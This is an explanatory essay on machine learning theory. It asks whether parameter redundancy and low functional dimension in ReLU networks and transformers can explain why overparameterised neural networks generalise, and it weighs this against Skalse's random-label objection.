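# Can redundant parameters and low effective dimension explain why neural networks generalise?

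## The puzzle of generalisation and the appeal of counting parameters

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's outputs match a set of known examples, the training data, such as photographs with their correct labels. People who build networks want good answers on new examples, so they hold some examples back as test data and measure the network's error on them. A network generalises well if it does about as well on new data as on the training data.

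Hardt and Recht (2021), in their machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, define the generalisation gap as R[f] − R_S[f], where R[f] is the expected error of a predictor f on a fresh example and R_S[f] is its average error on the training sample S. If training reduces R_S[f] to zero, the gap equals R[f]. Many networks reach zero or nearly zero training error because they are overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit the training data exactly.

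Older statistical advice treats an exact fit by a very flexible model as a warning sign. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse (2023) illustrates why with a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 data points. Each point imposes one condition on the coefficients, so a perfect fit leaves about 450,000 degrees of freedom, and the data don't determine the curve between the points. A neural network with 500,000 parameters trained on 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in ten classes, has the same surplus of parameters, yet it classifies new digits well. Skalse adds that more parameters typically help the network but would probably hurt the polynomial.

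Measured results resemble the network half of this comparison. Hardt and Recht give figures for Inception, an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters, trained on the 50,000 training images of the ten-class CIFAR-10 benchmark. It made no errors on the training data. With two common precautions against overfitting (random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights), it classified 89.05% of test images correctly. Without them, it classified 85.75% correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The precautions added about three percentage points, so most of the success needs some other explanation.

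The mathematician Daniel Murfet distinguished two puzzles in the comments under Skalse's post. The first is how any overparameterised model can generalise at all. The second is why neural networks, out of all possible overparameterised models, generalise on real data. Skalse agreed that his doubts concerned the second.

### Why classical theory counts parameters

Suppose someone picks a single predictor before seeing any data. Its training error is then an average over n independent examples, so it is likely to be close to its expected value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the expected error exceeds the training error by less than √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, that bound is about half a percentage point.

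Training breaks the assumption because it picks the predictor using the data. Given enough candidates, some will fit the sample by luck. The classical remedy is a bound that holds for every candidate at once. For a finite collection of N functions, Hardt and Recht derive a gap of at most √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/n). If each of W parameters can take k values, there are at most k^W functions, so ln N is at most W ln k. The parameter count enters the theory through this limit, which grows in proportion to W.

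Real-valued parameters give infinitely many functions, so ln N must be replaced. The usual substitute is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the model can produce every possible yes/no labelling. Straight lines in the plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but there is no set of four points that they can split in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three. A line in the plane also has three parameters, and the VC dimension of a linear model typically equals its number of parameters. With VC dimension v, the bound on the gap becomes √((v ln n + ln(1/δ))/n).

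The VC dimension of neural networks is larger still. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, studied networks of ReLU units, which output their input if positive and zero otherwise. They showed that the largest VC dimension possible with W parameters and L layers lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. Depth multiplies the parameter count because, in their construction, the weights store labels as binary digits and successive layers extract those digits. Ignoring logarithms, the dimension is of order LW and the bound on the gap is of order √(LW/n), which is how Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) state the bound in *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*.

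For a yes/no version of the task, such as telling odd digits from even, Skalse's numbers (two layers, 500,000 parameters and 50,000 images) give an LW/n of 20, whose square root is about 4.5. A gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous, and the neglected logarithms make it worse. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million images. If the number of images stayed at 50,000, the dimension in the formula would instead have to drop to about 500, a thousandth of the parameter count. This is a crude estimate of how much redundancy an explanation of this type would need.

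A vacuous bound doesn't predict failure. The VC inequality covers the worst function the model can express and the worst distribution of data, and a network trained on photographs may be far from both. Classical theory can also bound generalisation without counting parameters. Hardt and Recht recall Vapnik's result that linear classifiers with weight vectors of length at most 1/γ, applied to data vectors of length at most D, have a relevant VC dimension of D²/γ², however many coordinates the data have. The puzzle arises only when data are scarce relative to what the model could fit. Skalse notes that, with unlimited data, any learner with finite VC dimension that minimises its training error ends up close to the best function it can express.

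### Double descent, and a correction to the polynomial contrast

Textbooks often draw test error as a U-shaped curve that falls as a model gains parameters, then rises as the model begins to fit noise. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve to larger models. In one experiment they fitted 10,000 MNIST digits with random Fourier features, in effect a two-layer network with a random, untrained first layer. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit the training data exactly, and a classifier of that size had no predictive ability. With more features the error fell again, ending below the bottom of the U. This pattern is called double descent. *Deep Double Descent* (2019) describes the same peak in ResNet18, a deep image network trained on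 CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, as its layers grow wider.

Polynomials can also generalise with more parameters than data points, as a reader noted under Skalse's post. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) works through an example. The true curve is y = 2x + cos(25x) on the interval from −1 to 1, and the model is a weighted sum of 1 to 200 Legendre polynomials, a standard family of increasing degree. At the threshold, where the number of terms equals the number of data points, only one set of coefficients fits the data exactly, and its curve swings widely between the points. Past the threshold, infinitely many sets fit exactly, and the fitting rule picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. With more terms, the rule can find exact fits with smaller coefficients and gentler swings, and the test error falls. Skalse's 450,000 spare degrees of freedom are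 therefore not redundant if the fitting rule uses them to find a smoother fit.

High-degree polynomials have a bad reputation partly because of the Runge phenomenon, in which the polynomial through equally spaced points on a smooth curve strays further from the curve as points are added. But in that classical setting there are always as many coefficients as points, so we can learn little from it about what happens when the coefficients far outnumber the points.

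What happens there depends on details that the contrast leaves out. Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation*, hold the data fixed and let the degree grow without limit. If they build the polynomial from the Chebyshev family and minimise the sum of squared coefficients, the fit still passes through every data point but shrinks towards zero nearly everywhere else. The fit doesn't blow up, but a flat line at the average would usually do better. If they use plain powers of x and minimise the sum of absolute coefficients, the fit stays provably close to the true curve, though only for suitable data points and curves whose power series has no negative coefficients. A rescaled Chebyshev family, in which high-degree terms are penalised more heavily, gives real double descent. They also conjecture that the Legendre family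 eventually degenerates as the unscaled Chebyshev family does, only more slowly, so the good result at 200 terms may not extend to 500,000.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, considers a degree-150 polynomial with larger penalties on the coefficients of higher-degree terms. It fits simple data with simple curves but can still fit pure noise exactly. Wilson argues from this example that overparameterisation is not a mystery specific to neural networks and that parameter counts are a poor measure of complexity. The polynomial examples support at least the narrower claim that the quality of an overparameterised fit depends on which of the exact fits the method selects.

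The contrast also has a numerical problem. Belkin and colleagues found that a network with several outputs reaches its threshold when the number of parameters roughly equals the number of examples times the number of outputs. For 50,000 digits in ten classes, that is 500,000 parameters, exactly the size of Skalse's network. His network is therefore at its threshold, while his polynomial is ten times past its own. Inception on CIFAR-10 is a better example because it is at more than three times the threshold by the same count. Some famous networks are not overparameterised by this measure. Fitting ImageNet exactly, with about a million images in a thousand classes, might take a billion parameters, which is more than many networks trained on it have.

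The peak is also less common than its fame suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues can remove it by penalising large coefficients, and Hardt and Recht note that in many practical cases error falls without a peak. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers, perhaps because standard training practices suppress it. The peak matters less for the puzzle of generalisation than the region to its right, where models with more parameters than they need to fit the training data keep improving as they grow.

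### From parameters to functions

Skalse distinguishes a model's parameters from the functions it computes, which the argument so far has treated as the same thing. The parameter space contains every possible assignment of values to the parameters, and the function space contains every function the model can express. The parameter-function map assigns to each point in the parameter space the function the model computes with those values.

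A polynomial's curve changes whenever its coefficients change, but a network can compute the same function with different parameters. The simplest example has two weights, a and b, in sequence, and computes f(x) = abx. The settings (2, 3) and (1, 6) both give 6x. The two parameters control only a single slope, so the functions form a one-dimensional family. Larger networks contain many arrangements of this kind.

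This suggests the hypothesis examined here, that neural networks generalise despite their size because many of their parameters are redundant, so the space of functions they can express has far fewer dimensions than they have parameters. Skalse accepts that there is redundancy but thinks there is much too little to explain generalisation, since networks can often fit even randomly assigned labels. He instead attributes generalisation to an inductive bias towards simple functions.

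The polynomials have no redundant coefficients, yet they can improve past the threshold, so redundancy is not necessary for an overparameterised model to generalise. It might still be the reason neural networks generalise.

The answer depends largely on what "dimension" means. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues use a table of derivatives with one column for each parameter and one row for each output on each input. Each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that parameter. The rank of the table is the number of linearly independent columns, and it counts the distinct ways in which small changes to the parameters can alter the outputs. The rank can measure three different things, depending on the parameter values and inputs used to compute it.

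- How many dimensions can the whole architecture express? Here one takes the largest rank over all parameter settings and all possible inputs. For f(x) = abx it is 1.
- How many dimensions are there around one trained solution? Here the parameters stay fixed and the inputs range freely, which gives the functional dimension at that solution. At a = 2, b = 3 it is again 1. At a = b = 0 it is 0, because a small change in either weight alone leaves the function at zero.
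- How many dimensions show up on a given dataset? This is the batch functional dimension, with both the parameters and the inputs fixed. If the only input in the data is x = 0, the output is 0 whatever the weights, and the count is 0 even at a = 2, b = 3.

The classical bound concerns the whole architecture because it has to hold for every function that training might have returned. A small count at one solution, or on one dataset, does not reduce it. The architecture's dimension in this sense also differs from its VC dimension, since the VC dimension of a deep ReLU network can exceed the number of parameters and the rank cannot. Inferring a small generalisation gap from a low rank therefore requires a further argument.

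## How redundant parameters lower the dimension of the function space

The redundancy hypothesis is true of deep linear networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, with no ReLU or other nonlinear step between layers. Suppose such a network has ten layers, each with 100 inputs and 100 outputs. Each layer has 10,000 weights, so the network has 100,000 in all. But the product of the ten matrices is a single 100 × 100 matrix, so the network always computes a linear map specified by 10,000 numbers. It can compute any such map, because nine of the layers can pass their input on unchanged while the tenth applies the map. Its functions therefore form a 10,000-dimensional set, a tenth of the parameter count.

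The other 90,000 dimensions correspond to symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that leave the function unchanged. Two neighbouring layers with matrices W₁ and W₂ together compute W₂W₁. If we replace W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹, where M is any invertible matrix, the product becomes W₂M⁻¹MW₁, which equals W₂W₁. M has 10,000 entries, and we can insert such a matrix at each of the network's nine junctions between layers, so there are 90,000 independent ways to change the weights without changing the function.

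Ten more layers would double the number of weights to 200,000 without letting the network compute any new functions. The VC dimension would also stay the same, because it depends only on the set of functions, so a classical bound that used the parameter count instead would be looser than necessary. Depth could still affect which linear map training finds. For the redundancy hypothesis to hold, something similar must happen in nonlinear networks.

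### Which symmetries survive a ReLU

With a ReLU between the layers, the pair computes W₂ReLU(W₁x), and M⁻¹ cancels M only if applying M before the ReLU gives the same result as applying it after. Most matrices don't meet this condition. Suppose M adds two neurons together, and their values before the ReLU are 1 and −1. Adding first gives ReLU(0) = 0, while applying the ReLU first gives 1 + 0 = 1. The only matrices that meet the condition multiply each neuron by a positive factor, reorder the neurons, or do both.

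Rescaling leaves the network's function unchanged because ReLU(λz) = λReLU(z) for any positive λ. If we multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and its bias (the constant it adds to its weighted inputs) by λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ, the next layer receives the same total. Since λ can vary continuously, each hidden neuron has a curve of parameter settings that all compute the same function, so it accounts for one dimension of parameter space that adds no new functions. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) uses this to prove that the dimension of the function set is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons.

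Reordering the neurons in a layer does not lower the dimension of the function space, although it creates an enormous number of equivalent settings. A layer of 100 neurons has 100! orderings, about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷, and they all give the same function if each neuron's outgoing weights move with it. But swaps are discrete, so they provide no direction in which one can move the parameters a little and keep the function fixed. The orderings divide parameter space into equivalent pieces, each with as many dimensions as the whole, just as a quarter of a square is still two-dimensional.

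The classical bound used the logarithm of the number of functions, which swaps reduce only slightly. For W parameters with k possible values each, that logarithm is at most W ln k, so each 16-bit parameter contributes ln 65,536, or about 11. Counting all the orderings of 100 neurons as one function subtracts at most ln(100!), or about 364. This equals the contribution of about 33 parameters, whereas a layer of 100 neurons with 100 inputs has 10,100.

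### Functional dimension in a seven-parameter network

To find the dimension exactly, we have to count all the redundant directions, including any that nobody has thought of. We can do this using the rank of the Jacobian, the table of derivatives described earlier. The functional dimension at a parameter setting is the largest rank the Jacobian can have there, over all finite sets of inputs, and an architecture's functional dimension is the largest value at any setting. Subtracting the functional dimension at a setting from the number of parameters gives the number of independent directions in which small changes have no effect on the function, at least to first order.

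Grigsby and colleagues work through a network with layers (1, 2, 1), meaning one input, two hidden neurons and one output. Its output is

ReLU(e·ReLU(ax + b) + f·ReLU(cx + d) + g),

with seven parameters, a to g. The outermost ReLU is a peculiarity of their definition, since most networks leave the last layer linear. At the setting (2, −5, −1, 4, 1, 1, 1) it makes no difference, because the number inside it is always positive. The graph there falls with slope −1 until x = 2.5, rises with slope 1 until x = 4, and then rises with slope 2.

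Six numbers describe this graph: the positions of the two bends, the three slopes and the overall height. Only five of them can be adjusted independently, because the middle slope is always the sum of the other two. This is because both hidden neurons are active on the middle piece, and only one of them is active on each outer piece.

The Jacobian gives the same answer. Where the first hidden neuron is active, the output changes at rate ex with respect to a, at rate e with respect to b, and at rate ax + b with respect to e. These rates satisfy

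a·(ex) + b·e − e·(ax + b) = 0.

Where the neuron is inactive, all three rates are zero and the equation still holds. The three columns are therefore linearly dependent for any choice of inputs, and the columns for c, d and f are dependent in the same way. Seven columns with two such relations have rank at most 5, and the inputs 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 give a rank of exactly 5. Both relations express the rescaling symmetry for small changes. For example, raising a and b by a small percentage and lowering e by the same percentage leaves the function unchanged to first order. The two rescalings therefore account for the whole drop in rank from 7 to 5.

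The functional dimension can be much lower elsewhere in parameter space. Suppose a, b, d, e and g are negative while c and f are positive. The first hidden neuron is then active only on the left, where it pushes the sum further below zero, and the outer ReLU turns everything below zero into zero. The output is flat until a single bend and then rises at slope fc. The position of the bend and the slope fully describe this function, so the functional dimension is 2 and the other five directions are redundant. The outer ReLU causes the whole drop from 5 to 2, since with a linear output layer both bends would be visible and the dimension would still be 5. This pattern depends only on the signs of the parameters, so it is not rare. If each sign is an independent coin flip, one random setting in 128 has it.

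### The exact dimension of most ReLU architectures

Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that if the input and every hidden layer of a fully connected ReLU network have width at least two, the functional dimension of the architecture is exactly the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. This equals the upper limit set by rescaling, so in nearly all fully connected ReLU networks, no other redundancy lowers the dimension at every parameter setting. Such redundancies would have supported the hypothesis by pushing the dimension well below that limit. Earlier theorems had covered only networks whose layers never widen, or whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input.

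A ReLU network with ten 100-by-100 layers has 101,000 parameters, including biases. Rescaling removes one parameter for each of the 900 neurons in its nine hidden layers, which leaves a functional dimension of 100,100. The linear network of the same shape, also with biases, has a functional dimension of 10,100. More generally, rescaling removes one of the n + 1 incoming parameters of a hidden neuron with n incoming weights and a bias, so a wider ReLU network loses a smaller share of its parameters.

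The proof needs only one region of parameter space where the function determines the parameters up to rescaling and reordering. No other redundancy can exist in that region, so the dimension there reaches the upper limit.

Grillo and Montúfar find the region by looking at creases. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, and each hidden neuron can add a crease along the inputs where it switches on or off. With two inputs, the creases of the first layer are straight lines. The crease of a second-layer neuron bends wherever it crosses one of these lines, because the first-layer neuron that switches there changes what the second-layer neuron receives. Where two creases from different layers cross, the one that bends belongs to the later layer, so the pattern of crossings shows which creases belong to which layer. The positions of the creases and the changes of slope across them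 then fix the weights. Rolnick and Kording had already described this way of reconstructing a network in 2020.

Their procedure requires the creases of every two neurons in adjacent layers to cross, and it requires the crossings to be visible in the final output. Visibility is not automatic. If all the neurons of a later layer are off somewhere, the output is constant there and any earlier creases vanish. Grillo and Montúfar therefore build a network that meets both requirements, one layer at a time:

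- They give the first layer nearly parallel creases, which cut a bounded region of inputs into slices without meeting inside it. They orient one neuron the opposite way from the rest, so that at least one neuron is on everywhere in the region.
- They pick a point on each crease and look at the layer's outputs at those points. With n neurons this gives n points in n-dimensional space, which determine a single hyperplane. They then place the creases of all the next layer's neurons very close to this hyperplane, so that each of them crosses every crease of the layer before.
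- They move to a smaller region where the network built so far is linear and repeat the construction for the next layer.

Small changes to the parameters don't undo a proper crossing or switch off the neurons that keep it visible, so the argument holds for a whole region of parameters. It needs at least two neurons per layer, because a layer with one neuron passes on a single number, and creases that depend only on that number never cross each other. Grillo and Montúfar leave open whether the function can still determine the parameters of such a network, and they conjecture that in some architectures it never does.

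The theorem concerns the largest value over all parameter settings, so it settles what the architecture can express. It does not show how much of parameter space attains that value, which Grillo and Montúfar list as an open question.

### Attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, have some of the redundancy of the linear case. Their attention layers contain several heads, which move information between positions in a text. From the vector x at each position, a head computes a query W_Q x and a key W_K x. The inner product of position i's query and position j's key gives a score that determines how much i draws on j. This score depends on the two matrices only through the product W_QᵀW_K, so replacing W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves every score unchanged, for any invertible M.

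The value and output matrices have the same kind of redundancy. The head averages value vectors W_V x over positions and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O. No nonlinear step comes between W_V and W_O, so replacing them with MW_V and W_O M⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged. If queries, keys and values have k entries each, this symmetry and the query-key symmetry each have k² dimensions, so a head loses 2k² dimensions.

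The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124.4 million parameters. Its position vectors have 768 entries, and each of its 12 layers has 12 heads with k = 64. Each head has four matrices of 64 × 768 weights, for a total of 196,608 weights. Of the head's 196,608 parameter dimensions, 2 × 64² = 8,192 are redundant, or one in 24. The 144 heads together have 1,179,648 redundant dimensions, equal to 0.95% of the model's parameter count.

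Counting some smaller redundancies would hardly change this figure. For example, GPT-2 adds a bias to each key, which shifts all of a query's scores by the same amount and cancels when the head normalises them. Rescaling removes no dimensions from the layers between the attention layers, because their activation function, a smooth variant of ReLU, doesn't allow it.

The share also depends on the model's design. Within the attention matrices it is k divided by twice the length of the position vectors, so it falls if a model gets wider while its heads stay the same size. Many newer models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position before comparing them. M must then commute with the rotations, so the query-key freedom falls from k² dimensions to k.

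These figures count only the symmetries evident from the formulas, so they are a lower bound on the redundancy. The theorem for ReLU networks doesn't cover attention, and Grillo and Montúfar say that work on classifying transformer symmetries has only started.

### Redundancy at particular parameter settings

The symmetries discussed so far apply at every parameter setting, but a particular setting can have additional ones, as the drop from 5 to 2 in the seven-parameter network showed. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call any symmetry beyond rescaling and reordering a hidden symmetry and describe several ways one can arise.

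The simplest case is a neuron that never switches on. From the second hidden layer onwards, a neuron's inputs are outputs of ReLUs, so they are never negative. If all its incoming weights and its bias are negative, it outputs zero for every input to the network. Small changes to its incoming and outgoing weights then have no effect. In a network whose layers all have width n, this removes 2n dimensions beyond the one that rescaling had already removed. In 2022, Grigsby and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the probability that a network has at least one such neuron when its weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative. The bound is about 5% for ten layers of ten neurons, and below 0.02% for twenty layers of twenty. It falls quickly because each added input brings another weight that has to be negative.

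Other hidden symmetries involve more than one neuron. Two connected neurons may never be on at the same time, so the weight between them has no effect and the dimension falls by one. A later layer may remove detail that earlier layers created. The outputs of a layer may also all lie in a flat subspace. A neuron in the next layer can then tilt its crease without changing the network's function, as long as the crease still meets the subspace in the same place.

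Duplicate neurons are also redundant, but much rarer. If the two hidden neurons of the seven-parameter network have the same incoming weight and bias, the output depends on e and f only through their sum, and with a linear output layer the functional dimension drops from 5 to 3. The match must be exact, so settings with duplicate neurons have zero volume in parameter space and random weights never produce them, whereas settings with neurons that never switch on occupy a region of positive volume.

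A neuron can also be on all the time. Its ReLU then has no effect, so a group of such neurons in one layer behaves like a small linear network inside the larger one. As in the deep linear case, any invertible matrix close enough to the identity can mix them. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar show that k such neurons typically add k² redundant dimensions beyond rescaling, provided k is smaller than both the number of inputs and the number of outputs of the layer. If 50 of the 100 neurons in a layer were always on, and the neighbouring layers also had 100 neurons each, this would add 2,500 redundant dimensions among the roughly 20,000 parameters before and after the layer, a much larger share than rescaling removes. Random weights would almost never produce such a group, though, because each neuron in it needs 100 positive weights and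 a positive bias.

A network can have this much redundancy even when no neuron can be removed without changing its function. Grillo and Montúfar showed this, again with neurons that are always on. They put two of them in the last hidden layer, where together they contribute a linear map of rank two. The two neurons can be mixed freely, so there is continuous redundancy, but a single neuron can't replace them because it can only contribute a map of rank one. Removing a neuron anywhere in the network lowers the functional dimension by at least the combined width of the layers before and after it, which in a wide network is far more than the reduction due to mixing. Smaller versions of the network therefore can't compute most of these functions, so we can't measure redundancy by counting the neurons that could be deleted.

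### How often networks fall short of full dimension

Gegenfurtner and colleagues determine exactly when hidden symmetries occur in networks with two hidden layers whose first hidden layer is no wider than the input. Apart from a set of parameter settings with zero volume, such a network has them in three cases. In the first, some second-layer neuron has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on. In the second, some second-layer neuron has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it never switches off. In the third, every second-layer neuron has a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, while its other incoming weights and its bias are negative. Changing the second layer's biases can then compensate for a shift in that first-layer neuron's crease.

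All three cases depend only on signs, so Gegenfurtner and colleagues could bound the volume they occupy. Their formulas give a share of parameter space without hidden symmetries of between 84% and 92% when both hidden layers have five neurons, and between 99.0% and 99.5% when both have ten. Hidden symmetries in this family almost disappear as the layers get wider.

Depth has the opposite effect. In 2023 Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random initialisations for each of several architectures and estimated each network's functional dimension from the rank of its Jacobian. They used 100 times as many random inputs as the largest possible dimension, to avoid missing directions that show up on only a few inputs. In the table below, the input and hidden layers have the same width, there is one output, and depth counts the layers of weights. Each entry is the share of networks whose estimated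 dimension reached the maximum.

| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

At depth 6, nearly all the random networks seem to have some hidden symmetry. The estimates are lower bounds on the true dimension, so a few networks may have reached the maximum without being counted, but Grigsby and colleagues found that their conclusions didn't depend on the number of inputs used for the estimates. They suggest that activity varies more from neuron to neuron in deeper networks, which makes it more likely that some neurons stay off or that later layers erase what earlier ones computed. Wider networks were more likely to reach the maximum when the input dimension grew with the hidden layers, but slightly less likely when it was held at five.

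The other networks may have fallen only slightly short of the maximum, which these percentages don't show. Where most networks were at or near the maximum, the estimated dimensions clustered in peaks separated by about the network's width. At depth 4 and width 15, that spacing is about 15 dimensions, or 2% of the maximum of 690. A neuron that never switches on would lower the dimension by 30 in that architecture, and an idle connection would lower it by only one, so neither fits the spacing. Grigsby and colleagues suspect that the cause is flattening by later layers or outputs confined to a subspace.

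They also give the most promising version of the redundancy hypothesis. They argue that parameter settings with low functional dimension correspond to simpler functions, which are more likely to generalise. At such a setting, the parameters can also move in more directions without changing the function, and hence the training loss, so the loss should be flatter around it. Some research suggests that stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to find flat regions. If so, training might lead networks towards settings with low functional dimension, even though the architecture as a whole loses only one dimension per hidden neuron.

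For now this is a conjecture. Grigsby and colleagues measured untrained networks and left the effect of training to future work. Even if training ends at such settings, we would still need an argument linking low dimension at one solution to a small generalisation gap.

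## The objection that the reduction is too small

Joar Skalse's objection concerns the architecture as a whole, whatever training does with it. His argument in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that redundancy is real but too small to matter has four steps:

1. Take the MNIST training images with their correct labels, add the test images with random labels, and try to fit a network to the combined set.
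2. This often works. The network can therefore express a function that is right on every training image and no better than guessing on the test images.
3. The random labels were arbitrary, so the network can express a vast number of such functions. Among the functions that fit the training data, more generalise badly than well.
4. Training still tends to find the good ones. Limits on what the network can express don't explain this, so the explanation must be an inductive bias.

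Skalse gives no figures and cites no experiment for the second step, but other researchers have run nearly equivalent experiments, and most of the rest can be worked out by arithmetic.

### How far the bad functions outnumber the good

The third step counts functions, but a network can express infinitely many. The count becomes finite if we treat two functions as the same whenever they assign the same labels to the test images. With 10,000 test images and ten classes, there are 10^10,000 possible labellings, or about 2^33,219.

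Suppose a labelling is good if at most 10% of it is wrong. To build one with k errors, we choose which k images to get wrong and then one of nine wrong classes for each, which gives C(10,000, k) × 9^k possibilities. Adding these up for k from 0 to 1,000 gives about 2^7,854 good labellings. So about one in 2^25,365 of all possible labellings is good.

This leaves the argument a wide margin. Even if redundancy ruled out all but one in 2^25,000 of the bad labellings and kept every good one, the bad ones would still outnumber the good by about 2^365 to one. Redundancy would have to remove more than 25,365 of the 33,219 bits (logarithms to base 2), or 76%, for the good labellings to be in the majority.

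A few training runs can give evidence about all 2^33,219 labellings because the labels are drawn at random. If a network could fit only half of all labellings, it would fit ten random ones in a row less than once in a thousand attempts.

### The random-label test

The standard evidence that networks can fit arbitrary labels comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They gave all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained several networks on them, with the same settings as for the true labels. Since the random labels are unrelated to the images, a network can fit them only by memorising. The table shows their results without random cropping or a penalty on large weights.

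| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% |

After training on random labels, all four networks classified about 10% of the test images correctly, which is the rate for guessing. Memorising took only a small constant factor longer than learning the true labels. On ImageNet, a larger Inception model fitted 95.20% of about 1.28 million random labels from a thousand classes, although Zhang and colleagues had not retuned the training for random labels. With a penalty on large weights, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random CIFAR-10 labels, but AlexNet did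 not.

Inception's generalisation gap was about 14 percentage points with true labels and about 90 with random ones. Its architecture, parameter count and VC dimension were the same in both cases, so none of them can explain the difference. The architecture's functional dimension can't explain it either, because it doesn't depend on the labels.

The smallest network in the table failed to fit 0.66% of the random labels, or 330 images, but this hardly weakens the result. For any labelling of the 50,000 images, about 2^3,905 others differ from it in at most 330 places, out of about 2^166,096 possible labellings. If a typical labelling differs in at most 330 places from one the network can express, the network must be able to express at least about 2^162,000 labellings.

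Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n points with d coordinates. The proof projects the points onto a line and gives each point a hidden neuron that switches on just before it. The first point activates only the first neuron, so we can set that neuron's outgoing weight to match the first label. The second point activates the first two neurons, so we set the second neuron's outgoing weight to correct the error left by the first. We then set the remaining weights in the same way, one point at a time along the line.

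All the neurons in the theorem's construction share one set of d incoming weights, whereas an ordinary fully connected layer has a separate set for each neuron. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, which Zhang and colleagues cropped to 2,352 numbers each, an ordinary layer would need more than 117 million weights. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the networks in the table can memorise their training data. The evidence that they can comes from the experiments.

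### The size of the reduction in dimension

The two fully connected networks meet the conditions of Grillo and Montúfar's theorem, so their functional dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. For the network with one hidden layer this is 1,209,866 − 512 = 1,209,354, a reduction of 0.04%. For the network with three hidden layers it is 1,735,178 − 1,536 = 1,733,642, a reduction of 0.09%.

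By a rough estimate from the classical bound, 50,000 images would guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 only if the dimension in the formula were about 500. For the smaller network, that is 0.04% of the parameter count, whereas the actual dimension is 99.96% of it.

Treating networks that differ only in the order of their neurons as the same network barely helps here either. For a layer of 512 neurons, it saves log₂(512!), or about 3,875 bits, which is enough to store about 242 parameters at 16 bits each.

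Transformers have more redundancy, but the share is still small. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, counts 1,473,409 redundant dimensions in GPT-2. That is 1.2% of its 124.4 million parameters (van Nierop gives 1.3%, using an older count of 117 million). The figure exceeds the 0.95% from the attention heads because it also includes rotations of the space of position vectors, which leave the network's output unchanged if all the weight matrices rotate to match. The share is smaller in larger models. Van Nierop gives 0.7% for GPT-2 XL (1.56 billion parameters) and 0.3% for the largest LLaMA (65 billion).

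The LLaMA figure is probably too high, because LLaMA rotates its queries and keys, which leaves less freedom to mix them. Redoing van Nierop's calculation with the smaller symmetry gives about 0.18%. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, outside a negligible set of parameter settings, an attention layer by itself has no symmetries beyond the known ones, with or without the rotations. Any large redundancy that holds throughout a transformer's parameter space would have to come from the way its layers combine.

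A more direct check compares a network with a model that has about as many parameters and no redundancy. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained a small ResNet with 269,722 parameters on CIFAR-10, alongside a linear classifier whose inputs were pixel values and their pairwise products. Both fitted the training data perfectly, but the ResNet classified 92% of test images correctly and the linear model 49%. The paper reports 298,369 parameters for the linear model, which would make the two nearly equal in size, but that number matches the count of input features. A ten-class linear model needs a weight for each feature in each class, so its true size may be about three million. The two models still generalise very differently despite both fitting the training data exactly, but the comparison doesn't hold dimension fixed.

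### Networks that fit the true labels and still fail

Skalse's networks must also fit the real training labels, so an experiment with only random labels doesn't quite match what he describes. Zhang and colleagues also tested a mixture, in which they gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random label with some probability and left the other labels alone. The networks fitted the resulting labels perfectly at every noise level. If we call the images with random labels the "test set" and the others the "training set", this is Skalse's experiment on CIFAR-10.

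In a similar test, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (*Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, 2017) trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus a "confusion set" of randomly labelled ones, and reached zero error on both. So the second step of Skalse's argument holds, at least for CIFAR-10 and networks of this size.

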